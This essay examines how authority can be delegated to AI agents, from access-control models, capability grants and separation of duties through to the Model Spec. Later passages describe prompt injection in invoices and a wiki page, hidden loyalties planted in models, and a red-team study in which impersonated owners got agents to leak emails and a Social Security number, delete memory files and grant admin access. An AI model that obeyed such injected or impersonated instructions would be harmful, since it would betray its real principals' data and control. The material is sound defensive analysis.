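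Role-based access control has no defence against a harmful sequence of individually permitted actions, because it checks one user and one permission at a time. If a role contains twenty permissions, its holder can perform any of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five actions. Most are harmless or pointless, but whoever approved the role reviewed only the twenty permissions, not the sequences they allow.

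A human manager could split the invoice too, but she would probably realise that this got around the limit, and she would worry about losing her job. Bucci and Lu observe that older rules assumed delegates who could interpret ambiguity, ask for clarification or decline to act, and that automated systems do not replicate this judgment. That seems too strong for current agents, which can ask questions and often do. But a company has only weak control over its agent if it relies on the agent to notice when it is getting around a limit.

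Adjusting the scope of the role helps only up to a point. If the role is narrow, the agent's actions are repeatedly refused, and AWS warns that staff then tend to add permissions after each error without asking whether the agent should have attempted the action at all. Broadening the role reduces refusals but creates more ways for things to go wrong.

Limits on how the agent may use a permission work better. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of a network-operations role that covers three tools. A holder can look up the status of network equipment only in data centres whose names match a set pattern. The system also hides unlisted tools from the agent, caps how often it can use each tool, and limits the permissions any role can have. A weekly cap on the invoice agent's total payments to one supplier would have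 stopped the split payment, if someone had thought to set one.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) treats the role as an upper bound on authority, with tighter limits for each task. This makes the premise much easier to defend, because a role can define the most that the work might need even if it can't specify what the work needs today. But it also weakens the conclusion, which now supports using roles as an upper bound and does not show that an agent should always have all the authority its role allows.

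### When the real decision-maker is somebody else

A role can also fail to match how a company works. Daniel, the accounts-payable manager, officially decides which suppliers to pay first when cash is short, but everyone asks Ruth, the operations director, because she knows which suppliers will stop deliveries. Human staff learn this within a month. An agent that follows the role will pay suppliers in whatever order Daniel approves them, and the company may run out of packaging.

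*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) is mainly about this gap between documented and practised authority. Shariff argues that companies have always had such gaps and that people have quietly used their judgment to make up for them, which stops once an agent takes over the work. His framework describes each piece of authority by six elements: who acts, what they do, what they do it to, in what context, by what chain of justification, and how far practice differs from the documented arrangement (the "DNA-Coefficient").

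The entry for Daniel's authority would record that the accounts-payable manager may choose the order of payment for approved invoices when cash is short, because the finance director assigned that decision to the post. The coefficient would be high, because Ruth usually decides. Shariff proposes to estimate it by comparing decision logs with the official rules, mapping who consults whom, and conducting structured interviews with staff. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm a score before anyone used it.

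Shariff says he has not tested the method, and a pilot is still to come. Even with a reliable score, the company would have to decide whether to formalise Ruth's influence. It might be a sensible arrangement that nobody wrote down, in which case the company should give her post the authority. Or she might be favouring a friend's firm, in which case the agent is right to ignore her, and the finance director finds out because the agent doesn't do what everyone expects. So the gap is a good reason to check a role against practice before handing it to an agent, but it does not justify having agents follow informal influence.

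### Separation of duties

*Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive process among several people so that no one can commit fraud alone. The employee who adds a new supplier to the system should not also approve that supplier's invoices, because she could then invent a supplier and pay herself without an accomplice.

Role-based access control can enforce this by restricting who holds which roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues define a *static* rule as one that bars any user from holding *n* or more roles from a given set. If the set is {add suppliers, approve invoices, release payments} and *n* is 2, each employee can hold at most one of the three. A *dynamic* rule lets someone hold conflicting roles but not activate them in the same session. Their example is a cashier who is also authorised as a supervisor. Before she can approve a correction to a cash drawer as supervisor, she has to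 drop the cashier role, which requires closing her own drawer.

An agent can defeat the purpose of these rules without breaking them. The simplest case is one agent that serves two people. Daniel asks it to prepare a payment request, and the finance director has told it to handle routine approvals for her. The company's software records a request under Daniel's authority and an approval under hers, as if two people in different roles had acted, but one agent did both. If a forged invoice fooled the agent when it prepared the request, the same invoice will most likely fool it again when it approves the request.

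If the company gave the agent its own account and counted it as a user, this overlap would be exposed, because a static rule would forbid the agent from holding both roles. But the company could get around the rule, perhaps without noticing, by creating a "requesting agent" and an "approving agent" with separate accounts, which the rule would treat as two users. If both run on the same model with nearly the same instructions, they are likely to make the same mistakes. A dynamic rule wouldn't solve the problem either, because it restricts only which roles are active in the same session, so an agent could make a request in one session and approve it in the next.

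Accounting and consulting firms have begun to warn clients about the problem. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* cautions that agents could undermine segregation of duties, the accountants' name for the same principle, and that one agent may rationalise another's inaccurate output or unknowingly rely on it. Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* describes a single system identity that can propose, justify and post a credit to a customer's account. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* asks companies whether they check for conflicts across a whole transaction or only for each identity within each system. Several agents on four business platforms could together break a rule that each platform reports as satisfied. These firms sell advice on controls and are describing possible failures rather than actual losses, but the mechanism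 is simple enough to be credible.

Ferraiolo and colleagues note that organisations make collusion less likely by giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests. For agents, the equivalent would be to use different models with different instructions, and to put different people in charge of each agent. An engineer who can edit the settings of both the requesting and the approving agent effectively holds both duties, even if the list of roles assigns them separately. Keeping a human in one of the two roles is cruder and more expensive, but easier to verify.

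### Offices whose holders break the law

Obeying the accounts-payable manager's office is the same as obeying whoever holds it until the holder exceeds the job's limits. If the company's rules forbid managers from approving payments to their own relatives and Daniel tells the agent to pay his brother's firm, he is using his position to do something it doesn't authorize. An agent loyal to the office would refuse, even though one loyal to Daniel as the officeholder would pay.

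The stakes are much higher in government, where offices carry powers to search, arrest and tax. The law limits these powers, and officials sometimes ignore the limits, but their need for other people to carry out their orders has often held them back. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by several legal scholars, lists reasons why a president's subordinates may resist. The law protects them from dismissal if they refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute them if they comply, and they have their own moral commitments. Subordinates also leak information. The scholars see no reason to expect such resistance or leaks from AI agents by default, since developers will optimise them for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

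O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, call agents of this obedient kind "AI henchmen". An AI henchman at the tax agency could pick out a president's opponents for audits without leaving any record of the decision. They propose instead *law-following AI*, agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break a core set of laws for them, including constitutional and criminal law. They would require this of agents that do the government's most coercive work, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. Congress could require proof that an agent follows the law before paying for it. They make no comparable demand of private companies, which they think lawsuits and law enforcement significantly restrain.

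Such laws currently bind only persons, so strictly speaking an agent cannot break them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would therefore make agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights.

Punishing officials who give illegal orders may not be enough, because legal immunities protect the US government and its officials from many lawsuits. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also think public servants should refuse illegal orders in the first place, rather than obey them and accept the penalties. They prefer law to a developer's ethical principles as a source of limits, because elected legislatures make law and courts interpret it. They add that human agents have a duty to obey only lawful orders.

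An agent that refuses unlawful orders has to judge which orders are unlawful, and this can be difficult. If the head of a tax agency orders more audits of a particular industry, she could be setting a reasonable priority or punishing an industry that funded the opposition. Whether the order is lawful depends largely on her motives, which the agent may have no means of discovering. An agent that refuses a lawful order overrules an official who answers to an elected government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge much of this difficulty. Their open questions include how agents should handle legal uncertainty, which laws they should have to follow, and whether requiring them to follow the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret it for the executive branch.

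Human officials also have to judge whether orders are legal, and few people conclude that they should obey every order. But a thousand officials will read an unclear law in various ways, and one who gets it wrong affects only her own cases, while a thousand copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistake. That mistake could be wrongful obedience as well as wrongful refusal, so the risk favours a short list of clear prohibitions, with doubtful orders going to a human lawyer or a court, over obedience to every order. An agent that will not fabricate evidence is easy to defend, but one with a general mandate to second-guess its agency's lawyers would be much harder to justify.

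Somebody also has to check that the agent is loyal to the law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* warns that developers could train a model to secretly favour a particular official. In one experiment it cites, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model, and auditors found it only when they had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data. The US bodies in a position to carry out such checks belong to the executive branch, which has the most to gain from a model that favours it. The Foundation would therefore give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, or to a similarly independent body.

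*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes another approach, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which takes some of the legal judgment out of the agent. It would register each agent as a "legal object" tied to one or more identified legal persons, human or corporate. A digital legal instrument, such as a contract written partly as code, would govern the agent, and a system would check the agent's acts against it as they happen. The instrument could include a clause that brings in the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment.

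Blycha and colleagues argue that existing protocols can show an agent had technical authorisation, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. Registration would address this because the bank or a court could look up the instrument and the person behind it. It would also tie an agent to both an office's limits and an accountable person.

Somebody would still have to interpret the law when drafting the instrument, and a clause that refers to "the legislation in force" does not resolve what unclear legislation means. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the framework among AULA's limits. Their open questions include how to govern the registry, what attacks the system must withstand and whether it works in practice. AULA is a detailed proposal, but governments would need to build or recognise the infrastructure, so Priya's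 company could not adopt it alone.

### Who assigns the roles

None of these arrangements restrains a person who can change the lists, as the consultant could with his copy of the staff directory. An HR administrator who can add anyone to the role of accounts-payable manager could add himself, instruct the agent to pay a supplier, and then remove himself. Someone who can edit PA can instead change what every holder of a role may do, without appointing anyone.

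In *Role-Based Administration of User-Role Assignment*, Sandhu and Bhamidipati use roles to govern who can assign roles. Under such a scheme, Priya's company could allow the HR administrator to appoint people to junior posts but require the finance director to appoint the accounts-payable manager. It could also apply separation of duties by forbidding anyone who assigns a role from holding it. This limits who can take control of the agent and leaves a record of who appointed whom.

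Shariff expects agents to make this kind of control more valuable. In his view, office politics continues, but the leverage shifts to whoever sets an agent's objectives and permissions. He proposes a separate audit of who that is. In many companies, it may be an engineer or an outside consultant whom nobody thinks of as powerful.

If an agent obeys whoever the staff directory lists as accounts-payable manager, and the company later asks it to keep that directory up to date, the agent can choose whom it obeys. The company can prevent this by denying the agent access to the field that lists the manager. But whoever restricts that access is using an administrator's role, which someone else must have assigned, and the first administrator cannot have received that role from anyone in the system.

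## Authority tied to a single task, and ways to combine person, role and task

In a third arrangement, a company can attach authority to a single task. The bank receives a payment order with a task grant, such as permission to pay $8,200 for invoice 4471 to the supplier's usual account by Friday. The bank checks that the grant is genuine and that the order fits it. It doesn't need to know whether Priya, Daniel or an agent sent the order.

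Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue for this approach in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They want services to ask "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?" instead of "Who are you?" Their main reason is that people constantly share permissions, and systems that look up a requester's identity or role make sharing difficult. If Bob may read Alice's file and wants Carol to read it too, he has to ask Alice to add Carol to the file's access list. If Alice is away, he will probably lend Carol his password. Agents make the problem worse because nobody can keep adding hundreds of short-lived agents to access lists and removing them.

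### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A *capability* is an unforgeable permission that identifies a resource and lets its holder act on it. The holder can pass it on, and can narrow it first but cannot widen it. For example, an invoice agent with a capability to pay listed suppliers up to $10,000 could give a currency agent a capability to pay one foreign invoice and nothing else.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy explains the need for capabilities with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, could write to the directory where it was stored because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so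 the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

A *confused deputy* is a program that, like this compiler, mistakenly uses its own rights for somebody else's request. The compiler had some authority from Tymshare and some from the user, but it could not specify which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command to choose between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

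The trainee exploits the same weakness when he emails the invoice agent to have a supplier paid. If the agent could pay only with a capability that arrived with the request, his email would not get the supplier paid.

Capabilities help less when an attacker influences the agent's reasoning. Suppose an agent has a capability to pay any listed supplier, and hidden text in one supplier's invoice causes it to pay that supplier twice. The capability is valid and covers both payments. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp describe this as a new form of the confused deputy, in which crafted input redirects an agent without breaking any access rule. A narrower grant doesn't make the agent harder to fool, but it limits what the attacker can gain. If the agent's only grant covers one payment of invoice 4471, it cannot pay that invoice twice.

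### How far narrow grants limit the damage

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested this assuming that an attacker completely controls what an agent's model writes. They built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and their tools. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and bound to the receiving agent's identity. It then checks every action against the token without consulting a language model.

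A simulation covered 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the broad credential that agents commonly share, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens it received and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision.

The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 is less impressive than it looks, because Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of the environment, and a broker that allows only delegated actions was bound to produce a small number. They put more weight on their finding that a compromised agent's reach stays the same however many tools a company adds. That seems right, but it follows from the design, so there was little need to test it. They used no live model, have not released their code, and work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

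Dantuluri and Sundi's review of existing software is more useful to a company deciding what to build. Three popular toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) did not restrict delegated authority by default. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, restricted it only partially. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph and read code or specifications for the rest, so their findings concern what the software provides, and developers may well have added their own controls.

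### Leaks, revocation and the right to issue grants

An agent may be a poor place to keep a grant that works for whoever holds it. Bucci and colleagues acknowledge in the problem space report that every kind of capability depends on a secret, and that nobody knows whether agents can keep secrets from someone who asks cleverly enough.

Binding the grant to one agent's identity helps because a thief then needs both the grant and the identity. But in one of Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, an attacker who could also present the victim's identity succeeded in using a stolen token. Binding also requires the bank to check who is asking, which the third position was supposed to make unnecessary. Alan Karp, who edited the problem space report, proposes keeping secrets away from the agent. A separate program that isn't an AI would hold them, use them at the agent's request and block dangerous requests.

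Grants are also hard to take back once their holders have passed them on. If Priya cancels a grant that the invoice agent has already narrowed and passed to the currency agent, the bank has to recognise that the currency agent's grant came from hers. It can if each grant includes the whole chain of grants it came from and the bank checks every grant in the chain against a list of cancellations. Expiry dates keep that list short, because the bank can remove a cancelled grant once its expiry date has passed.

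Bucci and colleagues think that forbidding agents to pass grants on makes systems less secure. A holder who can't delegate can still share the secret or make requests on someone else's behalf, and in both cases the log shows the wrong party. This objection is strong where holders run whatever software they like, but weaker for an invoice agent whose every action goes through a broker, because the broker could enforce much of the ban.

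Someone must also be entitled to issue the first grant in a chain, and that right has to come from outside the chain. At Priya's company, the issuer would be either Priya personally or whoever holds the job of accounts-payable manager. A task grant can therefore narrow the authority of a person or a role, but it cannot replace that authority.

### A logic with people, roles and agents

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic that can express all of these at once. The paper uses "principal" more broadly than usual, to mean any source of a request, including people, machines, roles and encryption keys. The logic's central relation is *speaks for*, written A ⇒ B, which means that if A says something, one may conclude that B says it too. For example, Priya's signing key speaks for Priya because a message signed with it counts as hers.

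They add two ways of building one principal out of others. "A as R" is A acting in role R, and "B for A" is B acting on behalf of A. The bank's list of those who may order payments could then contain this entry:

> InvoiceAgent for (Priya as AccountsPayableManager)

The invoice agent would not match the entry while working for Daniel, or for Priya in another role, such as travel booker. Priya would not match it without the agent either.

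To delegate authority, Priya signs a statement that lets the agent act for her, and the agent makes a statement accepting. Lampson and colleagues require both statements because a request made under the delegation carries both parties' authority, and neither should lend its authority by accident. In their system, a delegation typically lasted about 30 minutes, after which the recipient had to ask for a new one.

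The word "as" is easy to misread. In this logic, a role is a limit that a principal places on itself, much as an administrator might use an ordinary account for everyday work. Priya can adopt any role she likes, so "Priya as AccountsPayableManager" doesn't show that the company appointed her. For a job that different people hold in turn, Lampson and colleagues use "speaks for" instead. The company's directory would certify this:

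> Priya ⇒ AccountsPayableManager

The bank would list "InvoiceAgent for AccountsPayableManager", without Priya's name. Its software can derive from Priya's certificate that "InvoiceAgent for Priya" speaks for the listed principal, so it accepts the order. When Daniel takes over, the directory certifies him and lets Priya's certificate expire. The bank's list stays the same. The bank can therefore attach the agent's authority to a person or a role by choosing which of the two names to list.

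The logic can also express authority tied to a task, though less neatly. "Speaks for" normally covers everything A says, but Lampson and colleagues mention a weaker version that covers only certain statements, such as requests concerning one file. A task grant would use this weaker version to cover only the payment of invoice 4471. The logic also has an "and", so the bank could require both Priya and the finance director to make a request.

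Lampson and colleagues built most of this into a working system, which 50 researchers at their laboratory used by default. Each decision to grant access came with a formal proof, which the system could write to its audit log. Such a proof is only as reliable as its premises, including entries in a directory that a consultant may be able to edit.

### Intersection and union

The logic shows who is behind a request, but the bank also has to apply limits on amounts, and several may apply to one payment. Suppose the company sets these:

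- The role of accounts-payable manager allows payments up to $50,000.
- Priya, who is new to the job, has a personal limit of $20,000.
- The agent has a limit of $10,000.
- The task grant covers only invoice 4471, for $8,200.

Under *intersection*, the agent may make a payment only if all four allow it. Under *union*, it is enough for one to allow it.

| Payment | Role | Priya | Agent | Task grant | Intersection | Union |
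|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 4471, $8,200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Pay** | Pay |
| Another invoice, $8,200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | **Refuse** | Pay |
| Another invoice, $15,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No | **Refuse** | Pay |
| Another invoice, $45,000 | Yes | No | No | No | **Refuse** | Pay |
| Another invoice, $60,000 | No | No | No | No | **Refuse** | Refuse |

Under intersection, the agent can pay at most $8,200, the smallest of the four amounts, and only for that invoice. Under union, it can pay up to $50,000, the largest of the four, for any invoice that the role covers, so the three narrower limits have no effect.

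Few companies would choose union deliberately, but a careless set-up can produce it. If the agent holds Priya's token, a role and a permission of its own, and tries each in turn until the bank accepts one, it can do anything that any one of the three allows. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) states the safer rule that effective authority is the intersection of all the constraints, "never their union".

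Intersection works for several limits on one action, but it doesn't settle what an agent may do with several separate grants. One grant might let the agent update a supplier's bank details and another let it pay that supplier. Each is fairly harmless alone, but together they let the agent send the supplier's payment to any account. The threat model by Bucci and colleagues lists such combinations as a danger, while the problem space report, by some of the same people, includes combining grants among the things delegation must support. Both are right, since a foreign payment may well need one grant for the currency account and another for the supplier file. The company has to decide which grants an agent may never combine, and it can start from the duties it already separates among its staff.

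### Daily totals

A limit on each payment doesn't restrict how many payments the agent makes. Suppose the agent has a separate task grant for each of four $9,900 invoices. Each payment is below the $10,000 limit, so the intersection rule as it stands would allow all four, and would also allow a hundred such payments if each had its own grant.

With a daily limit of $30,000, the first three payments pass and total $29,700. The fourth would bring the total to $39,600, so the bank refuses it, even though the agent's grant for that invoice is valid. The agent has $300 left to spend that day.

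A daily limit on total payments is a crude control. In the earlier case of the split $36,000 invoice, a $30,000 limit would have stopped only the last of the four payments, after $27,000 had been paid. A rule against paying one invoice in several parts would have worked better. The daily limit is still useful because it limits losses from tricks that nobody has thought of.

The software also has to keep an accurate total when orders arrive at the same time. If it checks two orders against the day's total before recording either, it may approve both when there is room for only one. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, an agent has $5,000 of its monthly limit left and submits two $4,000 payments at once. Their system handles the requests one at a time, so it reserves $4,000 for the first before authorising payment and refuses the second because only $1,000 remains.

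### The Provable Authority protocol

That reservation is part of a protocol designed by ChainIT, where Blackburn and colleagues are executives. The protocol centres on an organisation's authority record, which specifies who may act, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long. Each change to the record creates a new version. Under the protocol, an agent has only the authority that somebody listed in the record has delegated to it.

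In the main example, the record lets Jane, a finance director, approve payments up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. It also lets her delegate authority to a purchasing agent, which may pay approved cloud-services suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month.

When the agent proposes to pay a $3,800 invoice, the system checks the proposal against the current record, reserves $3,800, and issues a credential that works once, for that payment only. The credential contains a *digest*, a short code computed from the payment's details. Software at the point of payment recomputes the code and submits the order only if the two codes match, so the payment won't go through if anyone has changed the amount or the destination account. The agent never receives unrestricted access to the bank account, much as Karp recommends.

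A $50,000 invoice from a new supplier is ten times the agent's limit, so a strict intersection would rule it out. Blackburn and colleagues let the agent prepare the payment, which Jane and a second person must then approve. They treat this as a separate route that rests on the two humans' authority and leaves the agent's limits unchanged. This is sensible, and most companies would need something like it. But the most the company can lose then depends on its most permissive route, and therefore on whether Jane and her colleague read what they approve.

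The evidence for the protocol is thin. Blackburn and colleagues describe a design and work through a scenario, but report no test, measurement or attack on a running system. They are fairly candid about what the protocol would not prevent, including deceived approvers, colluding staff and wrong data from a trusted source. The reservation and the digest are good ideas that a company could adopt without the rest of the protocol.

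### Users, roles and permissions in Drupal

The developers of Drupal, free software for building and running websites, face a version of this choice. In *Allow agents to have permissions, user or a role*, a post on the project's issue tracker, the developer marcus_johansson describes two problems. An agent working for a logged-in user has all of that user's permissions, which an attacker could exploit by putting instructions in the text the agent reads. An agent running on a schedule counts as an anonymous visitor and may have too few permissions to do its job.

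He suggests giving each agent permissions of its own, and asks other developers whether these should come from a user account, one or more roles, or a plain list. His post gives drawbacks for each:

- With user accounts, every add-on that supplies an agent would create another account, which someone might take over. An account also makes the agent seem more human than necessary.
- With roles, every such add-on would create another role, and sites would soon have too many.
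- With a list of permissions, the developers would have to rebuild a complicated settings page.

These drawbacks mostly concern clutter and programming effort and have little to do with who should hold authority. Such practical concerns probably decide many questions of this kind. The post leaves the choice open.

It is more definite about how to combine permissions. When a person uses an agent through a chat window, the agent should get the "least permissive combination" of its own permissions and that person's, which is the intersection rule. For the agent to publish an article, for example, both would need the right to do so. When an agent runs by itself, its own permissions would apply.

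The post also points out that Drupal's code cannot easily distinguish an anonymous visitor using the chat window from an agent running on a schedule. This would be a serious flaw under the proposed rules. Intersection leaves an anonymous visitor with almost no power over the agent, but if the software treated the visitor's request as a scheduled run, the visitor could do everything the agent is allowed to do. The agent would then be a confused deputy, so marcus_johansson suggests marking scheduled runs explicitly.

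Priya's company would have a similar problem with payments at 2 a.m. If the agent's authority is the intersection of several limits and nobody is logged in, Priya's limit no longer applies and the agent can do more than it could when she was logged in. The company could keep her limit in force by making the agent rely on a grant she signed during the day, but the grant might be out of date by the time the agent uses it.

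### Authority that lapses before the agent acts

Suppose Priya signs the grant for invoice 4471 on Friday morning, and the agent is due to pay on Monday. By then she may have left the company or be in hospital and unable to answer questions, Tomás may have paid the invoice by hand, or the agent may have changed. In each case the signature would still be valid and the grant unexpired, so checking only the grant would let the payment through.

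Programmers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use" because something changes between the check and the action that relies on it. In their threat model, Bucci and colleagues apply the idea to authority and conclude that systems must evaluate authority when the agent acts as well as when somebody grants it. What the system should check depends on why the authority lapsed.

If Tomás has already paid the invoice, the grant no longer serves a purpose. Acting on such a grant is called "ghost execution" in the threat model. The bank cannot tell from the grant whether the invoice is still unpaid, but the company's own software can look it up.

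If Priya has left, whether the grant is still valid depends on the capacity in which she made it. A grant she made personally should end with her employment, so the system has to check that she still works there on Monday. A grant she made as accounts-payable manager might remain valid until her successor cancels it, as delegations by Australian officials do, so the system has to check that she held the post on Friday. It can choose the right check only if the grant records whether she signed personally or as manager.

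Priya's stay in hospital is the hardest case, because she has neither left nor changed her mind. Bucci and colleagues want systems to track whether the person behind a grant can still confirm or withdraw it, using five states from normal to permanently incapacitated. If Priya stopped responding, authority would pass to someone she had chosen in advance. This would suit an elderly man whose agent manages his savings more than it would suit a company, which can name a deputy. But if the software wrongly classified him as impaired, it would stop accepting his instructions. Bucci and colleagues leave open who should have the right to decide that someone is impaired.

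Checking at the moment of action requires a source of current information that is always reachable. Lampson and colleagues observed that it is very hard to make one source both highly secure and highly available, so they combined two. A well-protected source issues long-lasting statements, and an easily reached one confirms them at short intervals. The system accepts a statement only if both sources agree. An attacker who takes over the easily reached source can delay a cancellation but cannot create new authority.

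Provable Authority adjusts the check to the risk. For a small payment to a known supplier, the system may rely on a recent signed snapshot of who holds what authority. The snapshot can be no older than the limit for that level of risk or the limit in the organisation's policy, whichever is shorter. A new supplier, a changed account or an irreversible payment requires a live check, and if the system can't get a current answer, it doesn't pay on the basis of the snapshot.

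Even with a live check, if Priya cancels the grant at almost the same moment as the agent sends the payment, the payment may reach the bank first, and no design can rule this out. A company worried about this could hold large payments for an hour so that a cancellation has time to arrive.

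## How an agent can tell who is entitled to instruct it

The bank can check a token or a signature when the invoice agent sends a payment order, but the agent often has only text to go on when somebody sends it an instruction. For example, an email signed "Priya" asks it to pay invoice 4471 today, and a chat message from "Daniel, the new accounts-payable manager" tells it to hold everything until Monday. The language model processes these claims about who is speaking the same way it processes the rest of the message.

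*Claimed authority* is a right to give instructions that a sender asserts in a message. *Verified authority* is authority that the recipient has confirmed through something the sender could not fake by typing, such as a login or a record the sender can't edit. "Obey Priya" and "obey the accounts-payable manager" are both rules about verified authority. Under either rule, an agent that relies on claims will obey whoever writes the most convincing message.

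### Who may instruct a model, according to its developer

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 27 October edition (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by source, and a higher level overrides a lower one. The right-hand column applies the ranking to the invoice agent.

| Level | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec itself | A ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction |
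| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | A rule for younger users |
| Developer | Whoever builds the application | "Pay only suppliers on the approved list" |
| User | Whoever uses the application | "Hold invoice 4471," typed into the chat window |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override | A default style of answer |
| No authority | Results from tools, quoted text, images, the model's own earlier messages | A supplier's emailed invoice |

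OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, including on 18 August and 29 October 2026. The October 2026 edition puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it also updates the ranking and gives clearer guidance on authorisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new edition with an earlier one and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged".

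The roles "developer" and "user" are positions in a conversation rather than jobs in a company. The 2025 edition defines a developer as a customer of OpenAI's programming interface and a user as someone who uses a product built on it. One person can be both. The application labels each message with its role, and the model cannot change the label, so Priya can't become a developer by typing that she is one.

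The label shows which route a message took, but not who wrote it. If a trainee uses Priya's unlocked computer, his messages carry the same "user" label as hers. Within one level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one, so if Priya and Tomás share a chat window, the agent should follow whoever typed last. The Spec leaves it to the company to say who outranks whom.

Email is harder. The invoice agent reads its mail through a tool, and tool results have no authority by default, so even a genuine email from Priya is only information. The company can change this with a developer instruction such as "follow emailed instructions from Priya". But then the model has to work out which emails are hers, and the ranking doesn't help with that.

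The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a similar ranking, with Anthropic at the top, then operators (the companies and individuals who build on the model), then users. It defines operators and users by their role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity they are, so an Anthropic employee who writes the instructions for an application counts as an operator. thezvi contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, but the two documents are similar on who may give instructions.

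The constitution distinguishes between an office and the people who work in it. When those Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. An individual employee does not have that authority just by working there. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and if it has strong evidence that someone at the company is trying to train it without authorisation, it should stop helping.

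This is the right rule for an office, but it is hard for a model to apply. An employee who has gone around the official process can write the same message as one who has followed it, and the model normally can't check which of them has approval. Anthropic therefore has to enforce the distinction mainly by controlling who can access the training systems.

Under the new Model Spec, the model should also have some doubt about instructions that seem to be in order. In one example, which would fit Priya's company, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, and one month the bank details change. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* says the model should stop. In another example, a user asks the model to apply the new security rules on a company's internal wiki, and the page includes an order to turn off two-factor authentication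 and give administrator rights to outside accounts. The model should ask before it changes any setting, since someone may have tampered with the page.

In both examples, the model can notice that the instruction is suspicious from what it would do, without knowing who wrote it. This helps protect against an impostor who has got into a supplier's mailbox. But OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The Spec is therefore evidence of what OpenAI intends, but not of what an agent will do when someone lies to it.

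### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports what some agents did when people lied to them. The researchers set up six agents on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, storage that persisted between conversations, and a shell for running commands on its own virtual machine.

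Each agent also had an owner, the person who configured it and could change or revoke its permissions. The agent's instruction files named the owner, and the software gave the model those files at every turn, but this did not let the model verify that the person writing to it was the owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

The agents did most of what non-owners asked, unless the request looked harmful. Two of them listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them. Another gave a list of 124 email records, with senders and subjects, to a researcher who claimed to be in a hurry, and then gave him the contents of nine emails unrelated to him. A fourth refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, then forwarded the whole email with the number in it.

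These agents seem to have checked whether a request was dangerous, when they should first have checked whether the person was entitled to make it. The answers often differ. If a trainee at Priya's company asks the invoice agent for a list of suppliers and their account numbers, the request looks like ordinary office work, but the trainee may not be entitled to make it.

Non-owners could also do damage without obtaining any information. One persuaded an agent to protect a secret by resetting its email setup, which cut the agent off from its mail but left the secret in the mailbox at the provider. The same researcher filled a mail server with large attachments until it stopped working. In another test, a non-owner got two agents to talk to each other for at least nine days at the owner's expense.

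In another case, an agent had published six researchers' names without their consent. One of the six used this to extract larger and larger concessions, until the agent deleted the names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. Its owner then told it that the server belonged to the agent and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and the agent immediately agreed to stay. The agent gave its owner's word more weight, but the owner intervened only after he happened to notice what was going on.

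#### A false owner

One researcher changed his Discord display name to match an owner's. In the channel where the agent had already refused him, it checked his account's permanent identifier and refused again. He then opened a private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. It deleted its memory and settings files, took a new name, and gave him administrative access.

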